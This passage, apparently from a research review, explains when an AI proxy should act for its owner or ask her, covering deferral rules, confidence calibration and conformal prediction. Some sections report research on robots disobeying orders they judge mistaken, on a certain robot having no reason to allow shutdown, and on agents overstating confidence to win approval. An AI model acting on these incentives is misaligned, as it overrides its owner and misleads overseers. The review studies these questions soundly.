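Chow's rule also requires the true probabilities. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the rule is not appropriate when the system has to estimate them from data, as any proxy does. Suppose asking costs 10 euros and a wrong decision costs 400. A proxy that is 98% confident calculates an expected loss of 8 euros from acting, so it acts. If it is right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is actually 40 euros.

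Eric Horvitz applied expected utility to software assistants in the late 1990s. His system LookOut was an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting, according to Mutlu's lecture slides on the timing of such help. The formula in course slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, distinguishes whether the user has the goal that the assistant has inferred:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

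Here p is the probability that the user has the goal, and u is the value of each outcome. A similar formula gives the expected utility of not acting, and the assistant chooses the option with the higher expected utility. One mistake can therefore count as worse than the other, which is not possible with a single L. For example, accepting a dinner she would have refused may be much worse than declining one she would have enjoyed.

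Research on learning to defer also accounts for the chance that the human is wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting a rare kind of melanoma. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They show that Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input.

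*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, if there is no penalty for asking, the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Adding a penalty for each query gives the rule at the start of this section. The method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and trains the model on examples of the expert's decisions.

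These methods were built for questions such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, which have a correct answer independent of the expert's opinion. For a proxy, the person's own choice is usually the correct answer. To learn when she is likely to be mistaken, the proxy would need a record of answers she later regretted, which most correspondence won't provide.

### Permission as well as confidence

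A proxy might be 99% sure that she would lend her cousin 1,000 euros. That is above the threshold of 0.978 for L = 1,000, so under the rule the proxy would send the money. But she hasn't agreed to the loan, and predicting that she would agree doesn't give the proxy her permission.

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose addressing this with a delegation envelope, a set of actions that a person or institution has authorised in advance. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at its boundary. Outside it, the agent has to refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing. Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. If the new flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more, the agent can hold the fare and draft a notification. It must ask about a fare increase close to the limit, and it can't buy a ticket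 or change an international itinerary without approval.

An action belongs in the envelope if it meets conditions on the meaning of the task, the evidence, the method and the agent's authority. When the agent can't be certain that an action meets these conditions, Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability that it does. This minimum rises with the severity of the action, though they don't specify how fast. They also note that a sequence of permitted steps can be forbidden as a whole, as when an institution lets someone draft a payment or approve one, but not both in the same workflow.

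The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested experimentally. It helps a proxy because a fixed limit, such as $200, still applies when the confidence estimate is wrong. The proxy still needs the confidence threshold, because she might hate a flight that the limit permits.

### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine has an incentive to let a human stop it. In their game, a robot is designed to maximise the benefit to a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. It is considering an act that is worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow or stop it. If she always allows acts that benefit her and stops those that harm her, the expected values are:

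- act at once: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- propose and wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose the act is accepting a dinner invitation, with a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Accepting at once is worth 4 on average (7 − 3). Proposing it to her first is worth 7, because she stops it whenever it would harm her. Deferring gains the difference of 3, which is the (1 − p)L in the rule for asking. Deferring never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

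The argument also gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch. But if the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by letting the person decide, and any chance that she will decide badly is a reason to act without her.

Whether the robot should ask depends on how disruptive the interruption is and how often she decides correctly. If the interruption reduces the value of asking by more than 3, the robot should accept the dinner without asking. If the interruption does no harm but she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, proposing is worth 7 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting at once when e exceeds 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

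They also derive a formula for the gain from deferring when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the belief, π(U) is the probability that she allows an act worth U, and π′ is its slope. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot gains more by deferring when it is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on what the act is worth to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both the assumption of a normal distribution and the original paper's model of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

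A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the value the robot provides, and that the loss grows with the number of options the robot has.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot might also do better than its orders if it learns what the human is trying to achieve. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and does what seems best for her, even if she ordered something else. They prove that with a correct model, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if she makes mistakes.

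The result can reverse when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that lacked some of the features that determined those preferences. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than the one that always obeyed.

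Suppose the woman in Lisbon declines dinners when a certain former colleague is coming, and her proxy has no data on guest lists. Her refusals look like lapses from her usual habit of accepting, so the proxy overestimates both its own chance of being right and her chance of being wrong. For a dinner with L = 40, it might use p = 0.95 and e = 0.10. Its threshold is then 0.85, so it accepts. If the true values are 0.60 and 0.02, accepting has an expected loss of 16, compared with 2.8 for asking.

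Milli and colleagues tested a way for a robot to check whether its model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any preferences its model allows would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this test, the robot continues to obey. The check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the simulated human's mistakes followed a simple formula, and real people's mistakes may not.

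Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. A proxy can do this by using e only to decide whether to ask. Once the person has answered, it can check that it understood her, but should then do as she says. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

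### The case for asking less

Even a person who knows what they want may make a proxy's decisions worse by reviewing them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people in groups of three. They played a bargaining game in which they traded coloured chips that had a different private value for each player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini-2.5-Flash, and could ignore the help on any turn:

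- the advisor recommended a move that the player could change;
- the coach commented on the player's own plan;
- the delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. But groups gained the most when they had access to the delegate. In an earlier study of groups without AI, a group's total gain averaged 0.537 of the highest gain possible. Access to the delegate raised that share by 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the advisor.

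The group's gain from the delegate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10, up from 0.033), though Zhu and colleagues call it significant in their abstract. The estimated gain for an individual player was smaller, at 0.028, and also not significant. The individual gain matters more to a proxy's owner than the group's, because a proxy works for one person.

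The researchers attribute the difference to how players used the advice. Players changed 29% of the trades that the advisor proposed, more often making them smaller than larger, and revised only 31% of their own offers after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may explain part of this, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to respond.

The game also left out the hardest part of a proxy's job, predicting what the person wants, because the experimenters had assigned a value to every chip. The experiment therefore supports letting a proxy act when the person's goal is clear and the hard part is achieving it, such as finding the cheapest flight that meets her stated conditions, but it provides little support for letting a proxy decide whether she should join the panel.

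The preference for the advisor affects the rule. One participant liked the advisor because "I still have full control", and people can dislike losing control even when the proxy makes the right choice. If losing control because the proxy acts without asking is as bad for her as losing 1 euro, the threshold for the 40-euro dinner rises from 0.93 to 0.955.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent shows the user what it plans to do and goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a set time. This takes her less effort than approving every action, although they caution that the benefit shrinks if she feels she has to check everything. It also works only if she can look in time. If an offer arrives at one in the morning and expires at three while she is asleep, a veto period gives her no more control than if the proxy had accepted without showing her.

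## How can a proxy estimate how unsure it is about its person?

The rule for asking depends on p, the proxy's confidence. A language model can generate this number directly, or a program can calculate it from the model's internal probabilities, from repeated answers, or from a separate statistical model of the person. Most of these methods produce a single number that doesn't show why the proxy is unsure, and the reason largely determines whether asking the person a question would help.

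### Two ways to be 75% sure

Suppose two versions of the proxy in Lisbon both estimate a 75% chance that she would accept a certain dinner invitation. The first has seen her answer two such invitations and accept both. The second has seen her answer 78, accepting 59 and declining 19.

A Beta distribution can describe each version's uncertainty about the share of dinners she accepts. Both start at Beta(1,1), which treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each acceptance adds one to the first number and each refusal adds one to the second, so the two versions end up with Beta(3,1) and Beta(60,20). The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), or 75% for both. The standard deviation is 19 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second.

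The first version has more epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data about the person and which asking or observing can reduce. Nearly all of the second version's uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from her own variability, and more data won't remove it. If θ is the true share of dinners she accepts, the variance of her next answer splits into the two kinds:

p(1 − p) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

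The left side is 0.1875 for both versions. The first term on the right, the epistemic part, is 20% of that total for Beta(3,1) but only about 1% for Beta(60,20).

To see what this means for asking, keep the earlier costs (2 euros per interruption and one mistaken answer in fifty) and suppose a wrong choice costs her 8 euros. The threshold for acting is then 0.73. If this were the last dinner, both versions should accept without asking, because acting has an expected loss of 2.00 and asking 2.16. If more dinners will follow, the two cases come apart:

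| | Beta(3,1) | Beta(60,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction now | 75% | 75% |
| Prediction if she accepts this one | 80% | 75.3% |
| Prediction if she declines this one | 60% | 74.1% |
| Expected saving on the next dinner | about 0.26 | 0 |

If she declines, the first version's prediction falls below the threshold, so it will ask about the next dinner too. If she accepts, it can go on accepting with more confidence. Averaged over both answers, the expected loss on the next dinner falls from 2.00 to 1.74. Asking therefore adds 0.16 to the expected loss now but removes 0.26 at the next invitation. The second version would go on accepting whatever she answered, so asking would not reduce its expected loss on the next dinner.

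Both versions should ask when the stakes are higher. For a dinner where a mistake costs 40 euros, the threshold is 0.93. Her answer settles this decision, even if the second version learns almost nothing from it about the next one. That version would have to ask about every such dinner.

Nobody knows exactly how much people's choices vary in this sense. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets in which people choose between two texts. The datasets contain no repeated questions, but the researchers infer from the usual reliability of psychological surveys that a person's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. It tends to be lower when people have no strong view or the two options are nearly alike. Simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, so testing a method only on them doesn't show whether it can recognise a person who wavers.

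The division between the two kinds also depends on what information the proxy has. If most of her 19 refusals came on evenings before an early flight, a proxy that reads her calendar could predict them, and much of the apparent variability would disappear.

### Does the prediction rest on her or on people like her?

An and colleagues want a home assistant to answer three questions about each prediction: how sure it is, whether the evidence comes from the group or the individual, and whether any remaining doubt comes from a changeable user or missing data. If it gets the second wrong, its other two answers can be wrong too.

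If the 78 dinner invitations had gone to other people in her profession, Beta(60,20) would be a precise estimate of how often such people accept, but far too narrow as a belief about her, because some of them may always accept and others never. The proxy's initial belief about her should be as wide as the spread of individual acceptance rates in her profession. If that spread is Beta(3,1), the proxy should still believe Beta(3,1) about her after seeing a million of her colleagues' invitations, because only evidence about her can narrow it.

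Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, measured how much each kind of evidence contributed in one case. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, and any two of them preferred the same screen 62% of the time on average. The researchers then treated each participant in turn as a new user and predicted that person's choices from the other 19. The method has four steps:

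1. Give all earlier users equal weight.
2. Show the new user the pair whose answer should do most to reveal whom they resemble.
3. Multiply each earlier user's weight by the probability that this user would have given the same answer, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. After up to eight such questions, predict new choices from the earlier users' judgments of similar screens, using the weights.

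Suppose there are only two earlier users, one who accepts a certain kind of dinner 90% of the time and one who accepts it 30% of the time. With equal weights, the predicted chance that the woman in Lisbon accepts is 60%. If she declines one, the weights become 12.5% and 87.5%, and the prediction for the next dinner drops to 37.5%. A question that both earlier users would answer the same way would leave the weights unchanged, so the method wouldn't select it.

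In the test, accuracy was 61.1% before the new user had answered anything and 62.1% after eight answers. Guessing would score 50%, so more than nine tenths of the improvement over guessing came from the group. In a second study with 12 new people, screens chosen by the personalised model won 60% of their comparisons, against 51% for screens chosen by a language model that had read each person's description of their taste. That study didn't include a version with equal weights, so it can't show how much of the personalised model's success came from the eight personal answers.

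What a proxy should ask can also depend on where its evidence comes from. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant relying on group data should ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. An assistant that already knows the general preference should ask about the situation, such as whether the user is working at the screen. For the conference panel, a proxy relying on group data would ask whether she likes speaking on panels, and one that already knows this would ask whether she has the energy for one this month.

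They also suggest a criterion for when to stop asking, based on Learning Progress Monitoring, a method that rewards a learning system for improving its predictions. A system that instead seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck on random things. By this criterion, the proxy should stop asking about dinners once her answers no longer improve its predictions, and treat the remaining error as variability in her choices.

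### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method, which works with any model that takes and returns text, is to have the model state its confidence as a number along with its answer. Early results were poor. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with questions on arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects. Most of the stated values lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the answers were right much less often than that. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each, or asking about the answer again in a fresh conversation, could reduce the overconfidence, though these prompts helped less with more capable models.

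Xiong and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, from failure prediction, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A proxy needs both. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a group of answers and 70% of them are right, replacing 95% with 70% fixes the calibration, but the right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. Prediction sets, which are lists of options built to contain the person's choice with a stated probability, have the same limit. They have to be long when the underlying score separates the options badly.

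*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) is an early test of models' self-rated certainty in predictions about people. Four models received a profile of a real person and two possible answers or responses, then predicted which one that person had preferred and rated their certainty from 1 to 100. Ratings of 80 or more counted as high certainty.

| Model and data | Right at high certainty | Right at low certainty |
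|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, preferred chatbot replies | 108 of 120 (90%) | 612 of 871 (70%) |
| GPT-4, opinion polls | 385 of 480 (80%) | 1,526 of 2,535 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B, opinion polls | 964 of 1,366 (71%) | 928 of 1,640 (57%) |
| GPT-3.5, opinion polls | 1,641 of 2,890 (57%) | 58 of 102 (57%) |
| Command R+, opinion polls | 2 of 2 | 1,856 of 3,013 (62%) |

GPT-4's stated certainty helped indicate whether its answers were right, but GPT-3.5's did not. GPT-4 stated high certainty on only 16% of the poll questions, and it got one in five of those wrong. On a harder task, predicting how people had responded to distressing news articles, it stated high certainty in only 4 of 506 cases.

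The researchers then cut the profile down to the person's religion. On the opinion polls, the number of high-certainty answers from GPT-4 fell from 480 to 10, as it should when a proxy loses its data. On the chatbot replies, it fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 were still right. Dong, Hu and Collier think that one reply was often so much better that nearly anyone would have preferred it. Much of the certainty in the first row of the table therefore probably came from what people in general like, and it wouldn't protect someone with unusual taste from wrong answers.

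Human strangers who saw the same profiles did about as well as GPT-4 on 300 poll questions. A majority vote of three people was right 63% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62% of the time. The models are now old, so the accuracies and the gaps between high and low certainty may be different for current ones.

Stated confidence has another weakness once it decides whether the agent may act. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives a formal model in which an agent reports a confidence r, its chance of approval depends on r, and it earns nothing unless approved. Its total reward combines a score for honest reporting, with weight w_C, and a reward for approved actions, with weight w_A. As an example, let the honesty score be −(r − p)², where p is the true chance of success, let the chance of approval equal r, and let an approved action be worth 1. The reward is then highest at

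r = p + w_A / (2w_C)

If w_C is 1 and w_A is 0.2, an agent with a 75% chance of being right does best by reporting 85% confidence. Anyone who trains a proxy to be both calibrated and free to act on its own confidence has to deal with this incentive to overstate it.

### Confidence after using tools

A proxy usually looks things up before it decides, and this can change its confidence without making it more reliable. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. They measured its average stated confidence on questions that it got wrong in every set-up, where the ideal confidence would be low:

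| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | web search | 88% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | web search | 86% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | running code | 97% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | running code | 97% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model seems to treat any results as support for its answer.

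They didn't test predictions about people, but a proxy that searches its owner's mail is in a similar position to the model that searches the web. A search for "panel" in two years of correspondence will return some messages whether or not they reveal what the owner thinks of panels. The proxy also gets no equivalent of an error message when it guesses her taste wrong, unless she supplies one.

Their remedy is to train the model with a reward that covers both the answer and the stated confidence q:

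- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the model's confidence affects its reward. If they are equal, the expected reward is highest when q is the true chance of being right. A right answer gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model can't make up for a wrong answer by reporting low confidence. An earlier reward lacked this gap. Training with it greatly improved the model's calibration, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 22%, compared with 43% under ordinary training.

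Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured after sorting predictions into ten confidence bands. The new reward lowered it from 0.53 to 0.30 on Natural Questions and from 0.61 to 0.19 on a set of unfamiliar questions, with slightly higher accuracy on both. An error of 0.30 is still far too large to rely on a threshold like 0.93. The experiments covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with known answers. For a proxy, the known answer would have to be the person's own choice, and one person has few recorded choices compared with the thousands of questions in these training sets.

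### Token probabilities, repeated answers and ensembles

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. A program can present the invitation as a choice between A for accept and B for decline, then compare the probabilities of the two letters. This takes only one run, but not every commercial provider gives access to the probabilities.

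Using the model's internal probabilities also works badly when the proxy writes freely. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false claim in which each word is likely given the words before it. Dong, Hu and Collier note from earlier research that models tend to be well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that later training on human preferences can make their calibration worse. In one of Xiong and colleagues' comparisons, methods that used internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60.5% of the time, compared with 52.2% for methods that used only text and 50% for chance.

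Another approach is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it gives the same answer. For M runs, the confidence in an answer is

C = (number of runs that give this answer) / M

If the proxy accepts the panel in 15 of 20 runs, its confidence is 75%. With 20 runs, chance alone can easily move this figure by 10 points, and the method takes 20 times as much compute as a single answer. Xiong and colleagues also varied the wording between runs or added a misleading hint, on the theory that a model changes its answer more easily when it is unsure. Sampling improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but all the methods did poorly on subjects that need professional knowledge.

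Runs can agree on a wrong answer, as Di Cursi and colleagues' repeated tests showed. And if only 15 of 20 runs agree, that could mean either that the person is changeable or that the model has little information about her.

An ensemble, a set of models trained from different starting points or on different parts of the data, can separate the two. If five models each give a 75% chance that she accepts a dinner, the uncertainty comes mostly from variation in her own choices. If they give 99%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 31%, the average is still 75%, but the spread shows that the data allow very different conclusions about her, so asking her is likely to help.

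Training several large models for one person would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to give the same model different random halves of her correspondence and measure how much its prediction varies. This would still miss errors that all the versions share. If the underlying model treats unusual people as more typical than they are, as the digital twins did, every version may agree that a woman who never goes to dinners will probably accept an invitation to one.

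### Variational reward factorisation

Statistical models of preferences can represent uncertainty about the person directly. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, start from a common way to personalise a language model. A shared network gives each response several scores, and each score reflects a different style, such as concise or formal. A user's overall score for response y to question x is a weighted sum,

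r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

where φ₁ to φ_K are the shared scores and w₁ to w_K are that user's weights. Earlier methods estimate one fixed set of weights, even for someone who has made only three choices. Variational reward factorisation puts a probability distribution in its place:

1. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices into a bell-shaped distribution over possible tastes. A choice that reveals little gets a wide one.
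2. The method combines these distributions, giving more weight to the narrow ones. The result gets narrower as choices accumulate.
3. Each style also has its own distribution, learned from all users. The closer the user's distribution is to a style's, the more weight that style gets.
4. To compare two responses, the method calculates the weighted average μ of the score differences and their variance σ² across the styles. The probability that the user prefers the first response is the logistic function of μ/√(1 + πσ²/8).

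The last step lowers the confidence when the styles disagree. If the first response leads by 2 points and the user's weight is all on one style, σ² is 0 and the probability is 88%. If the user instead has a weight of 0.75 on a style that favours the first response by 4 points and 0.25 on one that favours the second by 4, the average lead is still 2, but σ² is 12 and the probability falls to 70%.

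Lee and colleagues compared the method's calibration error with that of an ordinary preference model that treats all users alike. Both used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model.

| Data | Same model for everyone | Variational reward factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM (real people rating chatbot replies) | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR (real people rating summaries), 100 choices each | 0.135 | 0.076 |
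| TL;DR, 150 choices each | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The improvement is large on PRISM, where users averaged only 5.7 conversations each. In the last row the method did slightly worse, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when data are scarce. They didn't report calibration for other personalised methods, so part of the gain may come from personalisation itself rather than the treatment of uncertainty.

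The model was well calibrated, but its accuracy on PRISM was only 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for the model that treats everyone alike. On the simulated users, who never waver, it reached 95.3%. Since its calibration error was 0.027, its average confidence on PRISM must be close to 62%. With the costs of asking used earlier, a proxy with that confidence should act alone only when a mistake costs less than about 6 euros. The table averages over users, so it can't show whether the confidence was right for any one of them.

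A user's distribution can be wide because there is too little data or because the user's taste varies. Among four PRISM users, the width was 0.75 for one who had made 3 consistent choices and 0.56 for one whose 10 choices were spread over five styles. It was smaller for the other two, one with 19 consistent choices and one with 10 choices concentrated on two styles. A proxy would therefore also have to look at the number of choices to decide whether asking a question would help.

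The formulas give a further reason for doubt. In the second step, the combined width depends only on the widths of the separate choices, not on whether they contradict each other. Varied taste can therefore widen the result only if the encoder has already made the individual distributions wide. In the third step, a user's width affects the weights only if the styles differ in width. If they don't, it adds the same distance to every style and cancels out, so a user with very little data could still get a confident prediction.

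### A Gaussian-process model of approvals

A proxy that asks for permission collects data as it works, because each approval or refusal shows what the person will allow. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a program that learns from these replies which of an agent's actions to allow, which to block, and which to refer to the person. Ou assumes that each action x, in its context, has a hidden acceptability f(x), and that the person approves it with probability Φ(f(x)). Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so an acceptability of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval and an acceptability of 1 gives 84%.

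The program can't observe f, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ and a variance σ² for every possible action, including ones it has never seen. Evidence spreads between actions according to their similarity, which is the product of three factors:

- how alike the actions are, for example in the tool they use and whether they can be undone;
- how alike the contexts are;
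- how close together they are in time, with the factor falling as exp(−|t − t′|/λ).

If the person lets the agent write a file to one folder, the program becomes more confident about writing to a similar folder. If the person refuses to let the agent delete one database table, the program becomes more cautious about emptying another. The time factor gives older replies less influence on the estimate. If λ is 200 decisions, a reply from 200 decisions ago has 37% of the influence it would have based on the similarity of the actions alone.

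The estimated chance of approval is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). With μ = 1, this is 84% if there is no uncertainty (σ = 0) and 67% if σ = 2, so a lack of data pulls the estimate towards 50%. The program allows an action if the estimate is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the estimate is below a lower one, and asks if it is in between. The estimate for a tool with no previous data falls in between, so the program starts by asking.

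But 67% can also come from a person on whom the program has plenty of data and who approves such actions two times in three. The program computes σ separately and could use it to distinguish the two cases, but its rule for when to ask uses only the combined percentage. It would therefore treat Beta(3,1) and Beta(60,20), which have the same mean, alike.

Ou tested the program on a simulated supervisor, with 18 tools and 1,500 decisions per run. The supervisor grew more trusting, then abruptly lost that trust at decision 750. In the phase that included this change, the program decided 68% of the actions itself and got 97.3% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately decided every action itself and was right only 69% of the time. For a file-writing action that neither version had asked about, the full program was right in 98.7% of cases, compared with 66.7% for the simpler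 version.

The supervisor's replies followed the same formula the program assumes, which made them easier to predict than a real person's. Even so, the calibration error was 0.19. The program was underconfident here, mostly about actions unlike any it had seen, which leads to unnecessary questions. Ou knows of no public dataset that follows one person's approvals over time, so a realistic test would require collecting one first.

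The simulation also tested whether the program learns best from the actions it is unsure about. With the same number of questions, it reached 76.5% accuracy by asking about uncertain cases and 78.4% by asking about randomly chosen ones. The difference is small and varies between runs, but random choice also did better when the supervisor's trust never collapsed. Ou's explanation is that the program stops asking about a kind of action once it is confident about it, so it doesn't find out if the person has since changed their mind, whereas random questions still cover those actions.

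## How can a confidence score be turned into a limit on errors?

A raw confidence score doesn't limit a proxy's errors until someone compares it with the person's real answers. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) built digital twins of crowd workers. A twin answered a survey question itself if the language model gave its predicted rating a probability above 75%, and otherwise passed the question to the worker. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, and these answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose the threshold in advance, but they could measure the error only by asking the workers the same questions.

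### Correcting confidence against real answers

The simplest correction replaces each stated confidence with the share of past answers at that level that were right. If only 70% of the answers given at 95% confidence were right, 95% becomes 70%. Another method fits one curve to all the values, which takes fewer answers. For example, the best-fitting curve might take the square root of the odds. A stated 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, would then become 81%, and 80% would become 67%.

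Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, shows whether the correction worked. So does the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. The table applies them to the earlier example of ten invitations:

| Proxy | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
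|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (80% on five, 60% on five) | 7 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Same choices, 70% on all ten | 7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| After the update (90% on all ten) | 7 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss, 50% on all ten | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score penalises the coin toss. It also gives the original proxy a slightly better score than one that always reports 70%, because the original was more confident on the invitations it got right more often. But the Brier score also depends on how predictable the person is. If she accepts three quarters of her dinner invitations with no pattern, even a proxy that correctly gives each a 75% chance of acceptance scores 0.1875 (0.75 × 0.25).

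Calibration error looks too high when there are few answers. Out of five invitations, a proxy that is truly right 80% of the time will often match the person on three or all five, and either result counts as a gap of 20 points. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, because the measure ignores their sign. A perfectly calibrated proxy would show an average calibration error of about 0.15 on ten invitations like those in the first row, and about 0.02 on 500. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, though chance still affects it a lot over ten decisions.

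### Borrowing answers from other users

Few people will check 500 decisions for their proxy. A company with many users can pool their answers and then partly adjust the result to each person. Suppose that answers with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time across all users, and that the woman in Lisbon has checked ten of them and agreed with five. Her own record suggests 50%, but ten answers are weak evidence. A common compromise treats the group's rate as if it came from k earlier answers of hers:

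corrected confidence = (k × group rate + her matches) / (k + her answers)

With k = 20, the result is (16 + 5)/30, or 70%. If she had checked 100 answers and agreed with 50, it would be 55%.

The right value of k depends on how much the proxy's accuracy at this level of confidence varies across users. If the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, k is about 20. If it is 20 points, k is only 3, and her ten answers bring the estimate down to 57%. Pooling works worst for unusual people, because the proxy treats them as typical until they have answered enough questions.

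### Split conformal prediction

A corrected confidence is still only an estimate. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee: it builds a prediction set that contains the person's choice with at least a stated probability. The split version needs n decisions that the person made herself and that the proxy hasn't learned from. For an allowed error rate a, it has four steps:

1. For each of these decisions, take the confidence that the proxy gave to the option she chose and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the proxy rated her choice as unlikely.
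2. Sort the scores and find the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This score is the cut-off.
3. For a new decision, score every option in the same way and keep each one at or below the cut-off.
4. Act if exactly one option remains, and ask otherwise.

With n = 19 and a = 0.1, (19 + 1) × 0.9 is 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If the two largest scores are 0.70 and 0.90, the cut-off is 0.70, and the proxy keeps every option with at least 30% confidence. Suppose it gives 75% to accepting a dinner and 25% to declining. Only accepting remains, so it accepts. If it gives 65% to accepting and 35% to declining, both remain, so it asks the person.

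The guarantee comes from ranking the score of her actual choice in the new decision with the other 19 scores. If the new decision is like the old ones, her choice's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. Her choice stays in the set if its score takes one of the lowest 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. As Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Prune 'n Predict*, this works with any scoring method, though a bad one makes the proxy ask more often.

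The cut-off has to be one of the n scores, which requires (n + 1)a to be at least 1. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least 9 answers, 5% needs 19, and 1% needs 99. With fewer answers, the method keeps every option, so the proxy always asks the person.

Even with enough answers, the 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 answers she might have given. The true rate for the 19 she gave may be higher or lower, with about an 8% chance that it is below 80%.

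### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter. The model picks a letter, and the probabilities of the five letters serve as its confidence in the options. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the method may keep both options, and the robot then asks which bowl to use.

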